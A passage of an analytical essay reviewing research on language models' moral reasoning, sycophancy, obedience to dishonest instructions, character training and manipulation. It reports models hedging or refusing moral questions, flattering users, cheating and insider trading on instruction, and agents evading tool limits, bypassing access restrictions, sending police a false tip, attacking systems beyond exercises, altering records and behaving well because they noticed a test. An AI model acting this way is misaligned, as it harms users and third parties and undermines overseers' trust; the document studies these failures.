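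The team recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. For each case, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and another reviewed them, for a total of 23,018. The criteria cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, explains how the considerations interact, helps the person decide and avoids harmful advice. Their weights range from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something that would badly damage an answer.

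A model then answers the case, and a second language model marks each criterion as met or not. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, and an answer that does the opposite scores 0. In effect, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{weight of positive criteria met} + \text{weight of negative criteria avoided}}{\text{total weight}},$$

where the minus signs do not count when adding up the weights.

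Suppose the rubric for the unappealing meal had four criteria. The answer should recognise that the friend meant well (+3), consider how the food might make the user feel (+2) and suggest a tactful way to leave some of it (+2). It should not tell the user to ridicule the friend (−3). Ignoring signs, the weights add up to 10. An answer that recognises the friend's kindness and suggests a tactful way out, but doesn't consider how the food might make the user feel, earns 3 + 2 for what it includes and 3 for avoiding ridicule, so it scores 80. If it also recommended ridicule, it would score 50. A blank answer would score 30 because it doesn't recommend ridicule. In the real benchmark, negative criteria carry only about a tenth of the weight, so a blank answer earns little.

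The automated marker makes mistakes. Chiu and colleagues compared several candidates with human experts on 7,176 marking decisions and chose GPT-oss-120b. In its worst category, it scored about 76 out of 100 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy. GPT-5 did only about one point better and cost 80 times as much.

The team also checked whether the rubrics favoured one side of a dilemma. Experts wrote strong answers defending opposite choices in 30 cases, and the two sets of answers scored about the same. This partly deals with the problem of moral disagreement, though more than 70% of the philosophers came from the United States or Britain. Chiu and colleagues concluded that moral reasoning was still lacking in leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it did.

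### What models can list

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that this test underestimated the models. A philosopher writing a rubric tries to list everything that matters, whereas a model answering a dilemma usually develops one line of argument and leaves things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore had seven models write rubrics for 100 of the cases, and the same automated marker checked how much of the human rubrics theirs captured.

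| Model | Human rubric captured by the model's rubric (%) | Score of the model's ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The results for the three large models at the top are good evidence that ignorance did not cause their low scores. A model that leaves a consideration out of its advice can often name it when someone asks for a list of relevant considerations.

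The four small models make the result harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B has only 8 billion weights, yet it captured more of the human rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. On ordinary answers, the large models beat the small ones by 10 to 18 points, but on rubrics the difference almost disappeared. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify most of the relevant moral considerations. They are probably right, but a measure that barely separates Llama 3.1 8B from Claude Opus 4.6 provides little evidence about the rest of moral reasoning. A model can list "consider the friend's feelings" and "consider the user's health" without ranking them.

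Zhu and Lazar also argue that the human rubrics were too strict. The philosophers had been asked to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but many criteria required a particular argument or combined two requirements, as in "suitable and humane". GPT-5.4 proposed rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, which changed 44% of the 11,450 criteria checked. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of this increase is surely fair, because a good answer should not lose points for omitting one philosopher's favourite argument. But the rewritten test separates models less. Gemma 3 4B, which is smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, scored 89.0 on it, about one point below Claude Opus 4.6 and almost five above Claude Sonnet 4.

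The models' rubrics also contained considerations that the philosophers had missed. In 100 cases, across 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the human one. Of these, 185 of the models' points and 23 of the philosophers' were about deception or manipulation. Many of the models' other points were advice on how to reason, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some people would not call these moral considerations. GPT-5.4 helped decide which points were unique, and its own rubrics had the largest surplus of unique points, but each decision also had to pass a separate test of textual similarity.

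Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that none of this evidence settles whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons. Better evidence comes from experiments that change a detail of a case and record whether the model's answer changes.

### When irrelevant details change the verdict

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that sends it down another track, where it will kill one. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on different wordings of this problem. When the prompt only named the problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time and mostly refused or hedged. When the prompt described the situation in full before asking the same question, GPT-4o answered yes every time. Nine days earlier, it had answered yes to the short version 30% of the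 time. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters in between.

GPT-4o-mini usually said yes whatever the wording, even when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its seemingly more consistent answers can't have expressed a view about the trolley. The reasoning models o3 and o3-mini, which write out intermediate steps before answering, said yes between 86% and 100% of the time in every version. Their answers varied more on the footbridge problem, where saving the five means pushing someone off a bridge. When the prompt described the case in full, o3-mini's share of yes answers rose from 2% to 71%, largely because it stopped refusing to answer. Himmelreich warns against reading a refusal as a moral verdict.

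Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that their first study tested the models and 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did, even when acting would help more people.

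404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the size of these effects. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were, such as staying in a job that you hate but that helps many people. The models also leaned towards the word "no". When asked whether it was wrong to do something, and then whether it was wrong not to do it, people showed a gap of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no", and the models showed gaps of 9.8 to 33.7 points.

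In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, but the version with only the first stage of training had neither. So, at least in Llama, the training meant to make the model a better assistant seems to have made its moral advice less consistent.

A model's moral judgments should also stay the same when irrelevant context is added. For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 short texts and pictures, such as a description of a foul smell or a photograph of garbage, and placed them before moral questions. Most of the models were small, with 3 or 4 billion weights. Unpleasant texts made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 points less likely to choose the right action when the right action was clear. They made Gemma 3 4B 48 points more likely to call other people's everyday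 behaviour wrong. The judgments of GPT-4.1, the only large model in the experiment, changed less.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and letting Qwen3-4B reason before answering made little difference. In one case, after a story about a messy roommate, Qwen3-4B reasoned that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and might act accordingly. It predicted what the user would do instead of judging what the user should do, an understandable mistake for a system that first learned to predict text.

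In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) took 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" and made 27 versions of each by changing the person it was about. They asked nine models to call every version fair or unfair. The strongest model, Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, chose the correct label 76% of the time, while guessing would get half right. It called sentences about non-binary people fair about 24 points more often than sentences about men or women. The other eight models were older or smaller, including GPT-4o Mini and several versions of Llama.

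Part of the gender effect may come from the wording. Fernandes and colleagues marked gender with phrases like "as a man", and "You, as a man, deserve a raise" can suggest that being a man is part of the reason for the raise. A model could reasonably rate such a sentence as less fair. All nine models also classified sentences about "you" as fair less often than sentences about a third person, which is harder to justify.

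### Whether a model's verdicts fit together

A person who thinks physical harm is worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect, should think physical harm worse than disrespect. Choices that follow this pattern are transitive, and choices that break it can't come from a single ranking of wrongs. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for transitivity: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and a non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1. Each model compared violations of seven moral principles, two at a time, and chose the worse one. It judged all 21 pairs at each of six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation, producing 12 sets of choices.

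Let $P_{xy}$ be the probability that a model picks $x$ as worse than $y$. A set of choices fits a ranking if

$$P_{xy} \ge \lambda \quad \text{whenever } x \text{ ranks above } y.$$

The model only has to favor the right answer on every pair when $\lambda = 0.5$, but it has to be nearly certain of each one when $\lambda = 0.9$. Of the 60 sets, 36 met the lower standard and 8 met the higher one. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets meeting the lower standard and 6 meeting the higher one.

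These results are much better than chance, since random choices on the 21 pairs would fit a ranking in only about one set in 400. But reversing the order of the two situations in each pair changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

A model that serves many people might reasonably draw on several moral outlooks, as Haas and colleagues recommend, and no single ranking would then describe it. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a mixture of rankings could explain the choices, and it could in only 13 of the 60 sets. But when they averaged each model's answers, four of the five models seemed to share a sensible ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. Yet GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok had not produced their own average ranking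 in any single set. Studies that report only averages can therefore make a model's moral priorities look much more settled than they are.

All five models answered without reasoning first, so the experiment leaves open whether reasoning would make their choices more orderly.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested how nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, made decisions in simulated jobs. In one scenario, a support agent had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had already declined one because of the cost. The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings with five levels of stakes, and ran each combination 100 times.

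Libert and colleagues did not mark any choice as correct in these dilemmas. They measured whether a model's choices stayed the same across wordings ($S$), moved in one direction as the stakes rose ($M$) and avoided coin-flipping ($D$). In further versions, where everyone involved agreed on one option and the rules allowed it, they checked whether the model took it ($P$). The overall score is

$$C = \big(S \times M \times D \times \max(0, P)\big)^{1/4},$$

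so a model that fails completely on any one of these scores zero. Averaged over three scenarios, scores ran from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Eight of the nine models changed their rate of acting by more than 50 points between wordings in at least one scenario. The largest change, 99 points, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The same experiment also contains some of the best evidence that models respond to moral reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it cost the elderly customer very little, but only 2% of the time when it cost half her monthly pension. A good salesperson would also recommend it less often as the price rose. GPT-5.4 did so too at first, but recommended the upgrade more often again at the highest price.

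Libert and colleagues acknowledge that a high score would not prove competence, because a rigid rule with a few exceptions could also earn one. In a scenario about a chemical spill, several models got high scores by siding with the engineer however much was at stake.

### How far inconsistency counts against competence

People are inconsistent too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful. The order of presentation also affects people's moral judgments. We don't usually conclude from this that people can't make moral judgments, so inconsistency alone can't show that models don't make them.

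In Cheung and colleagues' direct comparisons, changes of wording affected models' moral judgments far more than people's. Hills's test for moral understanding, which Semler uses, requires someone to draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason. A paraphrase contains the same reason, so it should be the easiest case. If a model's verdict changes with the paraphrase, the model probably didn't base it on that reason, or at least not on that reason alone.

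The difficulty of the case also matters. Libert and colleagues chose dilemmas in which both options were defensible, so a thoughtful person might waver too. In another scenario, which tempted models to commit insider trading, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused almost every time, however much randomness the settings allowed. So some models are consistent when the answer is clear, although Shaw and colleagues found that small ones may not be.

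Newer models may be steadier in general. Cheung and colleagues tested models from 2024, and most models in the distractor and pronoun experiments were small or old. Wasson and colleagues and Libert and colleagues each tested some models from late 2025 or 2026 alongside older ones, but neither tested the strongest models now available. Their results don't suggest that each version improves on the last. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model in the transitivity test, while its successor GPT-5.4 came last in the test of simulated jobs, though the tasks were very different.

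The first premise of the central argument is that deployed systems make no moral judgments that could stop them from mistreating users. The evidence supports a weaker claim. Models encode a great deal of information about what matters morally, and this information sometimes affects their verdicts, but so do irrelevant features. This sensitivity to irrelevant features is a serious weakness in a safeguard. If a system refuses to pressure a confused customer under one wording of its instructions but agrees under another, an operator can find the second wording by trial and error, perhaps unintentionally.

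### Why people rate the advice so highly

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found that people rated a model's moral advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's, according to Maier's summary for Dolan.

Such ratings have some value, because people can often recognise callous or foolish advice. But a rater who reads one answer can't see how the model would have answered a different wording, and may not notice that it should have asked for more information first. An adviser who always sounded thoughtful but often reversed their verdict when the question was reworded could therefore do very well in such a comparison.

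High ratings are even weaker evidence because developers use people's ratings to train chatbots. A high rating therefore partly reflects successful training, including training in sycophancy where raters reward it. Cheung and colleagues found that the biases they studied appeared only in the version of Llama trained as a chatbot, so a model can become both more pleasing and less consistent.

A user can check for the most obvious inconsistency by also asking the question in the opposite form. If the answer to both "Should I tell her?" and "Should I keep it from her?" is no, the user has learned nothing about what to do, even if each answer sounds wise.

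## The gap between moral reasoning and conduct

Most tests of moral reasoning measure a model's judgments about what somebody ought to do, but users are affected by what the model itself does. A model that gives the right verdict may still not act on it.

### Knowing and doing

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar distinguishes analytical competence from practical competence. Analytical competence is the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and so to know which actions they support. Practical competence is the disposition to take those actions.

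Moral reasoning and good conduct can exist without each other. Someone may know exactly what they owe a friend and not feel like doing it, while a person who is bad at moral argument may treat people well out of habit. Reasoning can even get in the way of acting well. Bernard Williams imagined a man who sees his wife drowning and stops to consider whether morality permits him to save her before a stranger, and thought that such a man had "one thought too many".

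Language models can also have a good habit, such as openness, without understanding what it is for. In one of Libert and colleagues' simulated jobs, a financial company's agent had to decide whether to tell a customer about the company's data policy or just send a link. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always told the customer, even after the legal team had warned it that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

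Lazar thinks the best models now have analytical competence, at least for single cases described in text, and he suspects nothing fundamental prevents developers from turning it into practical competence. He admits this is a bet, since people who want to behave better don't usually start by studying moral philosophy.

When a model behaves badly, it may lack the right answer, or it may have the right answer available and do something else. The second explanation is more plausible if the model gives the right answer once the pressure to do otherwise is gone. Two common sources of pressure are instructions to do something wrong and users' wish to hear that they are right.

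### Sycophancy

Training on people's ratings rewards sycophancy whenever raters like being flattered, and they don't need to like it very much. Suppose that raters choose a flattering answer over a frank one 60% of the time. A reward model that predicts their choices will score the flattering answer about 0.4 points higher. Training then pushes the language model towards high scores, usually with a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving too far from where it started. The best balance between the two multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by

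$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold. A model that initially gave each answer half the time would then flatter the user about 98% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this balance exactly, but the calculation shows how a mild preference among raters can make a model flatter users almost every time. The model may still be able to write the frank answer, but it rarely does.

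In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, approved of what users had done or planned to do. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

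The Decoder describes one of these cases, in which a Reddit poster had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular reply explained that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told the poster, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable," and said it was unfortunate that the park did not provide bins.

The 51% figure needs care because the team chose only posts that the forum had condemned. The models could therefore disagree with the forum in only one direction, and even a fair-minded judge would side with some of the posters. But the forum seems unlikely to have been wrong about half of them, and Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used other people's judgments as the standard. They also gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature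 onto some work. Of the answers that took a clear side, 47% were endorsements, but the typical model took a side on fewer than a quarter of the statements.

The team ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to find out how flattery affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a model that was either sycophantic or frank.

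| Experiment | Belief in being right, after sycophantic replies | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone of the reply | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where willingness to repair the relationship fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. That is still a large drop for one short conversation about a real quarrel from the person's life. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had received frank replies from the AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

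All of these figures compare approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from frank replies making people more willing to apologise, and not from flattery making them less willing. The experiments also mostly measured what people said they would do, and did not check whether they did it.

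Participants trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI system than when they believed a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. They also rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back for advice. A developer that trains on such ratings, or on how often users return, will therefore reward the replies that make users less willing to apologise.

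AI systems wrote both the sycophantic and the frank replies for the imagined disputes, so AI can produce the better answer. This doesn't quite prove that the models could identify who was in the wrong, because the researchers chose each reply's verdict in advance.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway.

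The central argument predicts cases like this, since OpenAI never asked for flattery. The case also gives some support to the rival explanation, that the operator's pursuit of its own aims causes the harm. OpenAI chose to reward approval, it profits when users come back, and the worst of the flattery stopped once it restored the older version.

### Dishonest instructions

A model can also do wrong because somebody tells it to. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models respond to instructions to cheat. In the main task, a participant rolls a die ten times in private and earns as many cents as the number they report for each roll, so they can earn more by lying.

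In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent who would report die rolls for them. The instructions went to GPT-4 and to 975 other people, who could earn a bonus by following them. When the instructions asked for honesty, people and GPT-4 both complied more than 96% of the time. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, people complied with 42% of the requests and GPT-4 with 93%, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a research summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

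The team repeated the comparison with a tax. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of it to the Red Cross. People complied with 26% of the requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 with 61%. On the dice, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The models may have been more careful with the tax because tax evasion is a familiar wrong and lying about dice is not. It made no difference whether the person who wrote an instruction was addressing a human or a machine.

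Köbis and colleagues attribute the difference to a moral burden that people bear and models don't. A person who cheats on someone else's behalf has to live with having done it, and many would rather lose the bonus. This explanation fits the first premise of the central argument, though the experiments measured only compliance, not its cause.

The team's attempts to stop the cheating give better evidence about its cause. They added one of three messages to either the model's standing instructions or the end of the user's request: a reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a roll is dishonest, or a ban on misreporting any roll. If the models had cheated because they didn't realise it was dishonest, telling them so should have solved the problem. The reminders usually helped, but the ban at the end of the request worked best, so the models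 gave more weight to an order than to the reason for it. In the tax experiment, telling the models that misreporting is dishonest made no clear difference when the message was in the standing instructions.

GPT-4 was the oldest of the four models and the easiest to dissuade. Köbis and colleagues suspect that developers trained the newer models more heavily to please users. If so, obedience and sycophancy partly share a cause.

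An agent's conduct also depends on the people instructing it. When participants reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. When they had to tell a machine exactly which number to report for each roll, about 75% were honest. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. The vague goal let them benefit from cheating without having to ask for it. In a further experiment, participants who could choose an agent based on its past reports preferred dishonest ones, as the rival explanation would predict.

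Some models newer than those in these experiments do better. In a test by Libert and colleagues, three of them almost always refused to trade on inside information, but other models were much less reliable. Mistral Small 3.2 made the illegal trade between 59% and 76% of the time. DeepSeek V3.1 made it 5% of the time when the researchers removed randomness from its choice of words and 53% of the time at a moderate level of randomness, although this setting has nothing to do with whether insider trading is wrong.

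### Training character

Developers have tried to give models better dispositions by writing documents that describe how they should behave and training them on those documents. OpenAI's is the Model Spec and Anthropic's is Claude's constitution, which Askell and colleagues wrote with help from several Claude models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, describes the current constitution as a move from a simple list of principles to teaching the model how to think. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, the document gives reasons for the values it sets out.

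The constitution sets a higher standard of honesty for Claude than most people set for themselves. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as pretending to love a disappointing present. The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes part of the justification, which is that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as these systems become more capable and influential. When Claude tries to change somebody's mind, it should rely on evidence and argument, and appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It should also respect people's right to make their own decisions, and help them think for themselves so that they don't come to depend on it.

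OpenAI's 2025 versions of the Model Spec similarly tell the model not to lie, mislead users by omission, steer them towards an agenda of its own or flatter them. The Model Spec and the constitution differ more in method. The Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's above the operator's and the operator's above the user's, and works through many examples. The constitution also ranks the parties and contains a few absolute prohibitions, but it relies more on Claude's judgment. Lazar dismisses OpenAI's approach as a "souped-up content moderation policy", which seems harsh given how much of the Model Spec consists of general principles.

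Lazar argues for training judgment because an agent that can use a browser, a bank account and a company's files will face more kinds of situation than its developer can write rules for. If a person had to review every action, there would be little point in having the agent. Filters outside the model don't avoid the problem either, since they have to recognise wrongful actions to block them.

Askell and colleagues write that a narrow rule can teach a model the wrong lesson. A model taught always to recommend professional help when a user mentions feelings, even when this does the user no good, might learn to care more in general about protecting itself than about the user.

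The delegation experiments seem to suggest the opposite, because a flat prohibition worked better than an appeal to values. But the prohibition worked best when it named the particular task, in this case reporting dice rolls, and people can only write such a prohibition for tasks they foresee.

The case for character therefore depends on whether it carries over to situations the developer did not foresee. An experiment Lazar describes, run with Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury, gives some reason to doubt that it does. The researchers wrote 100 sets of seven statements, each set running from a weaker to a stronger version of the same thing, much as helping a thousand people is a stronger version of helping one. The models put the versions in the right order about 97% of the time. The researchers then asked them to choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. A model with settled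 values should choose the stronger versions more often. The best models scored only 70 to 80% on this consistency, although GLM 4.5 Base, a model without the later stages of training, scored 10%.

The models were more consistent on subjects close to those their developers had trained them to handle well. Lazar suspects that the trained character may not extend far beyond that training, and that elsewhere the model falls back on the mixture of characters it learned from the text it was first trained on. His team hasn't yet tested this. If he is right, character training will be weakest in the unforeseen situations it is mainly meant for.

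### What agents have done

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude models had taken actions on real websites that nobody intended. In some cases Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server. In others it got around a restriction to reach data that required payment or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool, and submitted a sensitive form.

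Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form for information about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. The model's job was to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it came to a page about a killing and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". It had seen nobody, and the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

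Anthropic had told Haiku 4.5, a small model it released in October 2025, not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not mentioned forms in general. A temporary worker with the same list would have understood that they must not pretend to be a witness to a murder. The incident supports Lazar's point that written rules leave gaps, but it counts against the idea that character training reliably fills them. Stronger models might have done better.

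Haiku 4.5 could very probably have said that sending the police a false tip is wrong, but nobody asked it. Lazar points out that whoever reduces a real situation to a few hundred words has already picked out most of what matters morally. A test question about a false tip makes it obvious that the tip is the issue, whereas on the web page the form was one more thing to fill in. The model may therefore have failed because it never considered whether the action was wrong, rather than because it judged the action wrong and did it anyway.

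That explanation doesn't fit another case. In the summer of 2026, Claude models working on hacking exercises attacked systems outside the exercises. In a later assessment, Anthropic edited the record of one such incident to make it clearer that the situation was real, and gave it back to Claude Mythos 5. The model acknowledged that real harm was now more likely and took offensive actions anyway. This is about the closest the evidence comes to showing a model recognise a reason to stop and continue regardless. The setting was unusual, because the model had instructions to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic adds that the models tried to end the task in some of the original incidents, and it considers the harmful behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

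Anthropic also reports substantial progress on tests in which earlier models resorted to blackmail, although newer case studies have found agents altering records and hiding a change to code. Good results on such tests can be hard to interpret. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's report on Haiku 4.5, the model that sent the tip nine months later. According to the report, the model often remarked that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its good behaviour there to show what it would do in a real situation.

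### Whether the judgment is there

The evidence on conduct supports the claim that a model's moral verdicts do not reliably control what it does, which is narrower than the first premise of the central argument. The verdicts sometimes do control conduct, as when three models refused to trade on inside information, but they often fail to when a model can gain approval, follow an instruction or finish a task by acting against them. This weaker premise is enough for the rest of the argument, because a safeguard that fails under pressure will not protect users from an operator whose goal creates that pressure.

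A model may also have no moral judgment to ignore. Libert and colleagues describe two explanations for why models' choices vary so much. A model may have a settled view but be prevented from acting on it by distractions and competing goals. Or it may have no settled view and produce whatever choice fits the wording of the prompt, so that its good answer to an ethics question and its bad conduct at work are responses to different prompts. Their results fit both explanations. An internalist about moral motivation would lean towards the second for any model whose verdicts never affected its conduct, but current models' verdicts do seem to have some effect.

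Uneven conduct alone isn't enough to decide between the two, because many people in the dice experiment also cheated when told to, and presumably most of them knew it was dishonest.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If a model has a settled view, developers can train it to act on that view when users flatter it, instruct it or give it a job to finish. Libert and colleagues think that if the model has no settled view, such training cannot be enough, and protection would have to come from outside the model, through limits on what the system can do and where operators may use it.

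## What counts as manipulation when the system has no intentions

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and the European Union's AI Act both forbid some forms of manipulation. But philosophers have mostly thought of manipulation as something people do on purpose. If it requires a purpose, a companion app that has learned to plead with users not to leave may not be manipulating them, even if a person who sent the same message would be.

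### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

Suppose a customer wants to cancel a meditation app. The company could say that the customer has used it every day this month and that rejoining later will cost more. If both claims are true, this is rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can think about and reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts it with manipulation, which means influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding".

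A company that threatened to publish a customer's private journal would be coercing that customer. A coerced person may reason perfectly well, and the threat works because it leaves them only one sensible option. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) point out in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that people usually know when someone is persuading or coercing them.

Deception gives people false beliefs, as the company would if it invented a cancellation fee. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation. But a manipulator can also use the truth. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tells a person about real plane crashes to keep them off a plane.

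A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. A company might list "pause for a month" above "cancel". People disagree about whether nudges are manipulative. Susser and colleagues think nutrition labels are not manipulative, because they help people reflect. They think putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it works outside people's awareness, though the benefits may still justify it.

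Defenders of nudges reply that some influence is unavoidable, because a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle answers that unavoidable kinds of influence can still be used wrongly. Passengers on a crowded subway can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

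### Five definitions

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The definition fits targeted advertising well. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements, but if a company did, a teenager who bought something would not know why the advertisement had appeared at that moment.

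Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows a case from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. He need not hide what he is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has tried to hide the strategy and failed, and they argue that people can take an influence into account once they know about it. But Janice could know exactly what her father was doing and still give in. Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim notices it. Regulators might then focus on training the public to spot tricks when they should be restraining the companies that use them.

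Another definition is that manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case if it worked as well as people imagine. But the definition seems to miss manipulative peer pressure, since a teenager who smokes to keep his friends may be right that he would lose them by refusing. It also covers too much. People often take a reliable person's word without deliberating, and a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can frighten smokers without telling them anything new, yet neither seems manipulative. We could count appropriate emotions as part of reason, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we would then have to decide which emotional appeals are appropriate, and the definition was supposed to settle that.

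Since each of these definitions misses some cases, some researchers combine several into a list. Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) reports that Kenton and colleagues did this for language models in 2021, counting influence as manipulative if it bypasses reason, tricks the person or puts pressure on them. The list covers both nagging, which is pressure, and gaslighting, which tricks people into doubting their own judgment. But a list also includes every case that any of its definitions wrongly counts as manipulation, and Kenton and colleagues admitted that theirs might be too broad. It could include a novel that plays on its readers' feelings. A list also doesn't explain what its items have in common, which makes remedies harder to design, since a disclaimer, for example, may expose a trick but won't stop nagging.

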